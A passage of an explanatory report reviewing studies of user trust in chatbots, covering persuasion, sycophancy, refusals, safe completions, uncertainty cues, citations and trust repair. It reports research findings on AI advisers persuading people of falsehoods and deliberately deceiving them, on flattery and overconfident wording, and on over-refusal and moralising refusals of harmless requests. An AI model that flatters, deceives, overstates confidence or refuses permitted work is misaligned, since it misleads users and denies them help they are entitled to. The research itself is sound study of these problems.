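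GPT-5's success in defending falsehoods should worry us more. In the fifth conversation, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they were arguing for the truth and 33% when they were arguing for a falsehood. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%. People could often tell that something was wrong with a human adviser's argument. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and much more likely to include mathematics, which may have made its errors harder to find. However, the experiment was too small to establish that the gap in persuasiveness between truth and falsehood is smaller for GPT-5.

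In the study by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants saw a chatbot that gave the same information in a friendlier style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" This style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the plain version would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the friendly one.

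Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters particularly when a chatbot is wrong, but their results don't really show this. When the chatbot was right, the estimated effect was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. That is still a problem, because it makes false answers more persuasive. Hardly anyone seemed aware of this effect. Only seven of the 199 people mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained how they decided whom to believe, and four of those seven said its cheerfulness counted against it.

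Earlier research on friendliness in chatbots had mixed results, according to Yazan and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues found that warmth didn't make people more willing to accept chatbots, while Takayanagi and colleagues found that people trusted an extraverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, may be the hardest failure to notice because it feels like good service. If a woman asks whether she was right to shout at her sister and the chatbot says yes, she has no correct answer to compare that with, and she may find the chatbot unusually perceptive.

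*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more, even though it made them less willing to repair their conflicts with others. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured similar outcomes, including whether people agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened". According to its title, labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. So knowing that a chatbot is flattering them may not protect users from its influence.

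Jones and colleagues also found a link between flattery and persuasion when they classified what the advisers said in more than 3,500 conversations. Among people who disagreed with the AI adviser, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high if it flattered them in its first message. The link remained after the researchers accounted for the length and tone of the participant's opening message. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so the adviser may have flattered people who already seemed easy to persuade.

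Other results from the same experiments suggest that chatbots don't need flattery to persuade people. GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, yet it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in their first conversation. Conciliatory remarks such as "that's a common thought" were associated with failure to persuade, perhaps because the advisers used them on people who were already resisting. Users can also find flattery excessive, though they are less likely to complain about a chatbot that agrees a little too often. OpenAI withdrew an especially sycophantic model in 2025.

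### How trust can rise as safety falls

People do care about errors when they find out about them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants learned whether a chatbot's answer had been right and then rated how likely they would be to recommend the chatbot. The average was 3.32 after a right answer and 1.60 after a wrong one. But people can react only to the failures they know about, and their number depends on two things:

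Failures that users know about = number of failures × share that users notice

Imagine that a company replaces its chatbot with a new version that writes better and sounds friendlier, but makes more mistakes:

| | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share that users notice | Wrong answers that users notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| New version | 150 | 20% | 30 |

If a new version of a chatbot were wrong 50% more often but its users noticed 40% fewer errors, they would probably trust it more. These numbers are invented, but the experiments suggest that fluent argument, and perhaps warmth, makes people more willing to accept false answers.

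A company that halves the errors nobody notices makes its chatbot safer but gains no trust by doing so. If it wants trust, it has more reason to eliminate absurd mistakes and offensive language, which users can see, than subtle bias, which they mostly can't. Surveys of perceived safety are also harder to interpret because users miss some failures. Tolsdorf's team found in their earlier survey that people thought discriminatory answers were less likely than false ones. That may be because discriminatory answers are rarer, or because people are worse at spotting them.

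Even when users notice a failure, they may not understand what kind it is. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had an adviser that deliberately deceived them and had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. They rated how likely it was that the adviser had made honest mistakes, and how likely that it had instructions to mislead them. The ratings averaged 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, so participants had little idea which was true. Someone who mistakes deception for an error about physics may stop asking that chatbot about physics but keep trusting it on everything else.

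## Do refusals make users trust a chatbot more or less?

Users who receive a refusal are less satisfied and less willing to use the chatbot again, and with some models they are more likely to end the conversation. There is much less evidence that refusals reduce trust. Refusals may reassure the people they protect, but those people are usually not the ones making the request, and the main studies of refusals did not include them.

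### The same words from different people

Companies train chatbots to decline requests that could lead to harm, such as those for abuse, weapons instructions or someone's private details. Over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, is hard to avoid because a chatbot usually has only the words of the request, not the reason for it.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the example of someone who asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time. The person may be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or may want jokes to rework into insults against a particular group. Suppose 1,000 people make this request and 10 of them mean to offend someone. A chatbot that refuses them all turns away 990 harmless requests to stop 10 harmful ones, and those 10 people can easily find jokes elsewhere. If the request were for help with explosives, stopping 10 people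 might be worth disappointing the other 990.

OpenAI's article *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives an example of a riskier kind of request, a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for a public holiday, doing a school project or building a bomb. The research paper of the same name (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how an older OpenAI model, o3, handled two technical questions about lighting fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the other, although they differed only in how suspicious they sounded. A chatbot that judges requests by their wording can therefore refuse honest users because of clumsy phrasing, or help a dishonest user who words the request well.

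### Five ways to answer a doubtful request

Zheng's team tested how 480 Americans reacted to different answers. Each participant used four chatbots, one for each category of risk: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. They made two requests to each chatbot, one with a harmless motive and one with a harmful one, both supplied by the researchers. For example, a participant asking which documents prove someone's identity might play an identity thief or a notary preparing for a signing. This produced 3,840 rated answers, eight per participant.

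Half the participants got full answers to their harmless requests and some form of refusal for their harmful ones. For the other half it was the reverse. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written all the answers in advance. The mean ratings below, from 1 to 7, follow from the study's published regression results:

| Type of answer | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
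|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance: everything requested | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Partial compliance: vague, general information | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Refusal with an offer of something safer | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Compared with full compliance, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Partial compliance also raised frustration 61% less than a flat refusal did.

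None of the questions measured whether participants would rely on the chatbot when a bad answer could leave them worse off. Satisfaction, frustration and helpfulness describe how the exchange went. Ethical appropriateness and transparency are closer to trust. Judging whether a chatbot is ethically appropriate resembles judging its integrity, and the Multidimensional Measure of Trust counts transparency as part of moral trust. Willingness to use the chatbot again is a poorer guide to trust, since people often use chatbots they don't trust.

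Participants rated partial compliance as the most transparent of the four alternatives to a full answer, although it was the least open. The researchers designed it to look cooperative while leaving out specifics, with no hint that anything was missing. A user who later discovered the omission could reasonably see it as a failure of integrity. The study measured reactions straight after each answer, so it can't show how such a discovery would affect trust.

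Participants preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. In that role, they rated the ethical appropriateness of full compliance at about 5.8 and of a flat refusal at about 4.1. With a harmless motive, the ratings were about 6.1 and 3.1. Participants therefore found refusal more appropriate when the motive was harmful, but still less appropriate than compliance.

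In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants reacted worse to a flat refusal when their motive was harmless than when it was harmful, as one would expect if unfair treatment annoys people more than fair treatment. The researchers say that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals, but they reached that conclusion by reading some terms in their statistical model separately instead of adding them together.

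This doesn't show that users want chatbots to help bigots, because the participants were acting and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in role. The researchers had also screened every answer to make sure it was harmless, so someone playing a person who wanted to offend people received ordinary classic jokes, which are hard to object to whatever the motive.

### Votes and abandoned conversations

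Real users dislike refusals too. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. He trained a program to sort the answers, distinguishing ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as having no access to today's gold price. The program agreed with his own labels 88% of the time.

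| Type of answer | Share of all its comparisons won | Share won against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | Not applicable |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Ordinary answers won only 36% of the time because 31% of their comparisons were ties. The penalty for ethical refusals was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the person had asked.

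These votes measure preference, and comparing answers side by side puts refusals at a disadvantage. A voter who sees a refusal beside a full answer already has what she wanted, so the refusal doesn't help her, but she might still trust the more cautious model with her children. The gap between ethical and technical refusals is hard to interpret because people get them for different requests. Someone who asks for a dark joke probably expects an answer, while someone who asks for the gold price may not.

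Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at whether people continue the conversation after a refusal. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever answer they get, so simply comparing refused requests with answered ones would be misleading. Kireyev instead compared nearly identical requests that got different responses from the same model, which can happen because chatbots compose their answers with some randomness. This comes close to an experiment, though some hidden difference between the requests could still affect the results.

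Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. A refusal reduced the share of people who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Koala users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points of that seemed to be due to the refusal itself, and even those could be chance.

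The effect of a refusal also depends on who is using the chatbot. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced further messages by 7.6 points among its general users but by 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky requests. In a similar sample for GPT-3.5, users tried again or pushed harder for what the model had refused in 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal. These users are unlikely to have stayed because the refusal won their trust. Leaving doesn't prove distrust either, because someone may accept the refusal and have nothing more to ask. Most of the models are old, and many of the people in these chat logs were enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to ordinary users today.

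### When the chatbot says it doesn't know

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, came closer to measuring trust, although the refusals they studied were unrelated to safety. They showed 599 Americans 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law, with answers that were true, false or missing. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. Half of those who saw refusals also got a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough information or that its information conflicted.

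Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 among people who saw two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 among those who saw four, an increase that could be due to chance. Explaining an occasional refusal helps, but people seem to lose patience with explanations when refusals are frequent.

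At the end, participants rated the whole system on 12 qualities, including "trustworthy" and "reliable", and said whether they intended to use it in future. The combined score was much the same in every group. People can evidently dislike individual refusals without thinking less of the chatbot. But participants who especially disliked uncertainty rated refusing systems 0.41 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the system that always answered.

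The refusals didn't increase confidence either. Participants rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never did. This counts against one version of the idea that visible limits reassure people, namely that a chatbot's answers seem more believable if it sometimes admits ignorance. The participants hadn't chosen the questions, though, so they lost nothing when the chatbot refused. They also had no reason to take "I'm unable to answer" as a judgment of their character.

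### Uselessness and accusation

Safety refusals could reduce trust in two ways. A refusal may make the chatbot seem incompetent. It may also feel like an accusation, and users are unlikely to see a chatbot as well-meaning if they feel accused. Pasch argues that a technical refusal sounds like a limitation of the system, while an ethical one can sound like a judgement of the user.

Recent chatbots do tend to phrase refusals as moral judgements. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, the newest from early 2026. The models declined 77% of the time and gave these reasons:

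| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The company's rules don't allow it | 6% |
| The model isn't able to do it | 1% |

The way chatbots refuse has also changed. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Of all refusals, 55% offered to help with something else and 39% provided a safer alternative. Li's team was most concerned about requests involving suicide and self-harm, where about 40% of refusals still described the request as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people in this position, who may already feel ashamed.

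Li and colleagues didn't test how users react. Most of the requests they used were ones a chatbot should refuse. It is fair to tell someone who wants to hurt people that this is wrong, but the same words insult someone whose request was innocent. If accusing users does reduce trust, we expect most of the loss to come from over-refusals.

In experiments, people responded better to refusals that gave a reason. According to Li's team, the roughly 105 participants in a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues found brief, unexplained denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants rated a refusal with a reason as more ethically appropriate than one without (4.5 against 3.6) and much more transparent (4.3 against 2.7). Some of those reasons mentioned possible harm, so mentioning harm doesn't necessarily offend people. But neither study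 isolated the effect of a moralising tone.

### Answering the safe part

OpenAI's answer to the problem, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is to train the model to judge the safety of its own answer instead of guessing the user's motive. It calls the result a safe completion. During training, other models score each answer for helpfulness and safety, both from 0 to 1, and the model receives a reward:

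Reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose someone asks the fireworks question. With invented scores, three possible answers might earn the following:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions for lighting explosives remotely | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal of the details, with advice on permits and certified equipment | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

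Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a seriously dangerous answer. A flat refusal also scores low, so the model learns to offer whatever help is safe. Explaining a refusal openly raises the helpfulness score, so a safe completion can be more honest about refusing than the partial compliance that Zheng's participants liked. When GPT-5 answered the fireworks question, it stated what it wouldn't provide and why before suggesting alternatives.

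To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers then compared their answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests connected with illegal or harmful activity. They also compared GPT-5 with o3:

| | Answers that reviewers considered safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
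| Same model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (trained to refuse) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (trained on safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows are better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. The first two rows suggest that a company can make answers more helpful without making them less safe. But OpenAI was testing its own method, and it didn't ask the reviewers whether they would trust either model. The results do weaken the assumption that a chatbot has to annoy people to protect others. Much of the annoyance comes from flat refusals, many of which are avoidable.

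### People who never see the refusal

The opposing view is that people trust a chatbot more when it has visible limits. Parents may be glad that it won't discuss certain topics with children, employers that it won't write abuse on work computers, and members of minorities that it won't produce slurs when asked. Pasch's theoretical explanation is that users can see a refusal as a legitimate safeguard, and therefore as evidence of benevolence and integrity, which are two of the grounds for trust.

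His own results went the other way, since ethical refusals did worse than technical ones. But those results, like those of Zheng, Kireyev and their colleagues, came from the people making the requests. None of these studies included parents, employers or people whom a hateful answer would target, so they don't test the claim on the groups it most plausibly applies to. The closest evidence of what bystanders think comes from OpenAI's reviewers, who compared answers to other people's requests and favoured safe completions as the better balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. However, the reviewers had no particular stake in the outcome, and they were comparing two cautious approaches rather than caution with full compliance.

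Requesters have some sympathy for the bystander's position. They judged refusals less harshly when a request was highly sensitive, and considered a flat refusal more appropriate when the motive was harmful. The same person can also be a requester in one case and a bystander in another. A novelist may resent a chatbot that won't write a racist character's dialogue, but be relieved that it won't write racist messages for others to send to her daughter's classmates.

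Unlike requesters, bystanders rarely see refusals. Muslims, for example, are unlikely to hear that a chatbot refused to write a stranger an insulting joke about them. They can learn about the chatbot's limits only from the company's rules, the news or their own tests. A refusal may therefore immediately reduce the requester's satisfaction without increasing the trust of the people it protects.

Companies can count the votes and departures of users who get refusals, but the people those refusals protect don't appear in the chat logs. Kireyev warns that a company could use his method to keep users engaged by refusing fewer harmful requests. Parents and employers have some power to resist this because they can choose a different product, but someone who is the target of a joke and doesn't use the chatbot has no such choice.

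Even so, bystanders gain nothing when a chatbot refuses the humorist with the coffee-table book. They and the requester disagree only because the chatbot can't reliably tell the humorist from the bigot, so to stop more of the 10 harmful requests, it has to refuse more of the 990 harmless ones. A person who expects to be the target of the jokes may think the extra refusals are worthwhile, even though the humorists are the ones refused.

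## Do warnings, stated doubt and safety ratings help users trust the right amount?

Warnings, stated doubt and ratings can all change how much people trust a chatbot, but they seldom help people much in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. General warnings have little effect. Stated doubt works better if the chatbot expresses it about answers it is likely to get wrong, and citations help people who open them. But citations, confident wording and good ratings also raise trust even when they are unjustified.

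Warnings, stated doubt and safety ratings leave the answer in place, unlike a refusal, so they can fail by making people reject good answers. Take the earlier example of a user who accepts 72 of a chatbot's 80 right answers and 15 of its 20 wrong ones. If a warning makes her reject a third of the answers she would have accepted, she accepts 10 wrong answers instead of 15, and her over-reliance rate falls from 75% to 50%. But she also accepts only 48 right answers, 24 fewer than before. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would miss that loss and count the warning as a success.

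### General warnings

The simplest warning is a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" beside the conversation. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw that line while using ChatGPT to make diagnoses took its advice about as often as students who didn't see it. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

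Warnings may leave trust unchanged because people already know what is in them. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people a video of a first responder questioning a chatbot about an emergency. Some participants first read that the chatbot was about 75% correct, and some of these also saw colours marking its more and less certain statements. Others were told nothing about its reliability. Trust was much the same in every group. But participants who were told nothing guessed, on average, that the chatbot was about 69% reliable, so the notice roughly matched what people would have assumed. The notice was also easy to overlook, since only a little over half of the participants who received it said they had seen it.

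A warning that reduces reliance may not improve judgement. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and on estimating quantities in pictures. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but people generally got no better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some became more confident after deciding badly.

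More specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that people caught more errors when they had a description of where an AI system tends to fail. A chatbot maker could warn, for example, that its product often gets local opening hours wrong. Users would then know which answers to check, but the maker would have to update the warning whenever the chatbot's weaknesses changed.

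*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested specific warnings about flattery. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had instructions to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the whole conversation. The table gives the difference each banner made, in standard deviations, compared with no banner:

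| Banner | Moral trust | Performance trust | Belief that they were in the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | No reliable change | No reliable change | −0.05 |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| The same, plus a warning that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, although none of the changes in the last column is statistically reliable. With the strongest warning, performance trust fell by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right fell by nearly as much, 0.09. The warnings may have slightly weakened the flattery's effect, but too little for the experiment to detect. They had even less effect on people's willingness to make amends. Everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether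 the same warning would also make people distrust a candid one.

### Doubt about a particular answer

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and everyone could look things up. In one group, half the answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."). In another, half did so impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The published estimates of accuracy imply the following rates of agreement with the search engine:

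| Wording | Right answers, no doubt stated | Right answers, doubt stated | Wrong answers, no doubt stated | Wrong answers, doubt stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

Stated doubt made people less likely to accept right answers as well as wrong ones, but it had a larger effect on the wrong ones. The researchers had added it at random, so the wording gave no clue to which answers were wrong. It probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own internet search for 34% of the answers with added doubt and 23% of the others.

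Overall, the first-person group answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for the group whose search engine never expressed doubt. People without the search engine did about as well as the first-person group (74%), which isn't surprising because the search engine was wrong half the time. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the search engine, although they rated its ability and honesty about the same. A company that adds such wording may therefore help its users but lose some of them.

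How much people rely on a chatbot's answer depends heavily on the exact phrase it uses to express confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants could accept a chatbot's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. They relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, although the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be.

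### Does the chatbot doubt the right answers?

Stated doubt is most useful when it matches how likely the answer is to be wrong. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers give some indication of this, but users see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the models' internal confidence with what people inferred from their explanations. When one right answer was paired with one wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. The same was true of people's confidence 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong.

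The researchers then had the models include "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in their answers, and people were more confident in the answers with surer wording. When the researchers analyzed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging its accuracy. This result was simulated, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

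Better judgement still didn't help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's would have been right 39% of the time. Kim's participants could look something up when an answer seemed doubtful. These people had only their own knowledge, and the questions were too hard for them, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of limited use.

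Steyvers and colleagues tested older models, but newer ones can also be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but got about 82% of its answers right. The confidence stated by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied more and was closer to its actual accuracy. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or higher, and only 9% had one below 50%.

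*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two models matched their confidence to their accuracy better than a human tester did on multiple-choice questions, but newer models weren't always better at this than older ones.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user checks only the answers it marks as uncertain. If 20 answers are marked at random, she will catch about 4 errors and check about 16 correct answers unnecessarily. If 15 of the 20 marked answers are wrong, she will catch 15 errors by checking the same number of answers. If the chatbot rates every answer as 98% certain, she will check none of them and miss all 20 errors.

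### Numbers, labels and colours

People disagree about what a confidence score means, even though it looks more exact than a phrase. Some of the eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

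In the same paper's experiment, each of 5,151 Americans saw one answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Many of the answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence. Among people who saw such signs, the average ratings of accuracy, from 1 to 5, were:

| What differed | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|
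| Whether the chatbot's confidence was high or low | 3.77 (high) | 3.62 (low) |
| Whether the answer was right or wrong | 3.77 (right) | 3.62 (wrong) |

Signs of low confidence lowered people's ratings of right and wrong answers only slightly, and by similar amounts. Even after seeing such a sign, people on average leaned towards thinking the answer was accurate, although some of the wrong answers were dangerous, including one that gave a starting dose of a drug five times higher than the correct one. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of confidence indicator made no detectable difference to their trust.

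Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer could in principle be more useful than scoring the whole answer, because it shows people what to check. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tried this in an experiment with 4,927 Americans, marking uncertain passages in orange and, for some people, confident ones in green. Highlighting lowered trust, though by less when green appeared alongside the orange. Nobody saw green on its own, so the orange may have caused the whole drop, although Li and Aral say that trust falls whether the AI's confidence is high or low.

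### Citations and shown reasoning

Li and Aral also found that adding source links to an AI search answer raised people's trust in it. The links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a better result, in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. The two findings are compatible because a link can make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens it, while a user who opens it may discover that it doesn't support the answer. The paper cautions that broken links or worthless sources would presumably not help.

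In the raw data from Kim and colleagues' study, participants clicked on a source in about a third of cases but said they had used the sources in roughly two thirds. Some may have counted reading the list of links as using the sources. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

Doubt may encourage people to open the source. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people quiz answers with either a supporting citation or an unrelated one. Participants opened 70% of the sources when the chatbot began "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't. When they had opened a source, they accepted 58% of the answers it supported and 16% of those it didn't. Their acceptance of all answers, opened or not, was as follows:

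| | No doubt stated | Doubt stated |
|---|---|---|
| Citation supports the answer | 63% (38 of 60) | 57% (34 of 60) |
| Citation is unrelated | 60% (36 of 60) | 50% (30 of 60) |

The paper's table doesn't support its summary's claim that doubt reduced acceptance when the citation was unrelated but had little effect when it matched. Doubt reduced acceptances by 6 in one case and 4 in the other, and a difference of two answers among six people is too small to mean anything. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and the paper doesn't say how often people accepted those. So the pilot suggests that doubt gets people to open sources, but not that it lowers their trust only in wrong answers.

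Chatbots also increasingly show their reasoning, but an explanation may make an answer seem complete without making it easier to check. Blanchard's team notes that explanations on their own made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested what happens when the reasoning is visibly flawed. They showed 68 people answers to factual questions, with reasoning that was either sound or contained an error. In their example, the chatbot correctly says that Miami isn't on the West Coast, but its flawed reasoning begins by placing Miami in California. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty or hesitation:

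| Reasoning shown | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Sound | 94% |
| Flawed | 86% |
| With a statement of certainty | 96% |
| With no such statement | 91% |
| With a statement of hesitation | 84% |

People did penalise bad reasoning, and several said they used the steps to check the chatbot's logic. If the other questions were like the one about Miami, those who rejected an answer because of its flawed reasoning were rejecting a right answer, but their reaction was still sensible because bad reasoning usually makes an answer less likely to be right. The effect of the last sentence is harder to defend. It appeared equally often after sound and flawed reasoning, so it was no guide to quality, yet changing it from hesitant to certain raised acceptance by 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for correcting the reasoning.

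### Ratings, seals and certificates

A certificate covers a whole chatbot, so it can't show which answers are wrong. It could still help people choose a better chatbot. Someone who accepts 90% of answers, right or wrong, will accept 18 errors in every 100 answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, but only 4 or 5 from one that is right 95% of the time. If a certificate leads them to choose the second chatbot, they will accept far fewer errors, even if they are no better at spotting them.

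It isn't clear that seals change trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, describes conflicting earlier research. Seals on shopping websites increased trust in one study, but another found no effect, perhaps because people didn't know what the label meant. A 2024 study found that AI certification labels had no effect.

The paper also describes a proposed "trust tipping point", below which a label raises trust and above which it adds nothing. If that applies to chatbots, an undeserved seal would raise trust most in the least trustworthy ones.

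One person interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) wanted a central body to issue AI labels so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Another worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. These are only opinions, but they point to a real difficulty, since a detailed label may be too technical for most people to understand, while a simple one requires them to trust whoever issued it.

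In Li and Aral's experiment, some participants saw what share of other users had supposedly found an AI answer helpful. The researchers had picked the figure at random, from 65–95% for some answers and 5–35% for others. People trusted answers with high ratings more than those with low ones, even though the ratings were unrelated to quality. A safety audit might affect trust more or less than anonymous votes, but most users would be no better able to tell whether the chatbot deserved its rating.

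Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company may warn of mistakes but also advertise its chatbot as reliable, which can cancel out the warning. In the United States, the company DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 after advertising, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Unlike a regulator, a customer usually can't demand the evidence behind such a claim and has to trust the company.

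## How fast is trust lost, and can it be repaired?

A few confident errors in a row can lower trust in a chatbot within minutes, and dozens of good answers may not restore it. But trust doesn't always fall faster than it grows. Apologies and explanations seem to restore some of the lost trust, though few experiments isolate their effect. Restoring trust isn't always good for users, because an apology can raise their trust in a chatbot that keeps making the same mistake.

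### Seven good answers for one bad one

Research on automation suggests that trust is hard to build and easy to lose. In the experiments that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews, a machine's failures changed its operators' trust much more than its successes did. A simple model shows what this would mean for a chatbot. Let T be a user's trust, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

After a good answer: new T = T + a(1 − T)

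After a failure: new T = T − bT

A good answer closes a fraction *a* of the gap between the user's current trust and complete trust. A failure removes a fraction *b* of the trust they have. Trust falls faster than it grows if *b* is larger than *a*.

Suppose that T = 0.7, a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. These are invented numbers, chosen to show the shape of the process. One failure takes trust down to 0.7 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.42, and it takes seven good answers in a row to pass 0.7 again:

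| Good answers since the failure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Even so, trust doesn't keep falling for ever. The lower it gets, the more a good answer adds and the less a failure removes, so it settles around the level where the two balance. If a share p of the answers are good, that level is:

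T = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

This gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.04) = 0.69 for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.50 for one that is right 80% of the time. If we read T as the user's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy, both figures are too low. Someone who reacts more strongly to failures than to successes will end up trusting the chatbot too little.

That assumes she notices every failure. If she notices only a quarter of them and takes the rest for good answers, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time will seem right 95% of the time, and her trust will settle at about 0.83. This is close to the chatbot's actual accuracy because her strong reaction to the errors she sees roughly makes up for the ones she misses.

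### What a run of confident errors does

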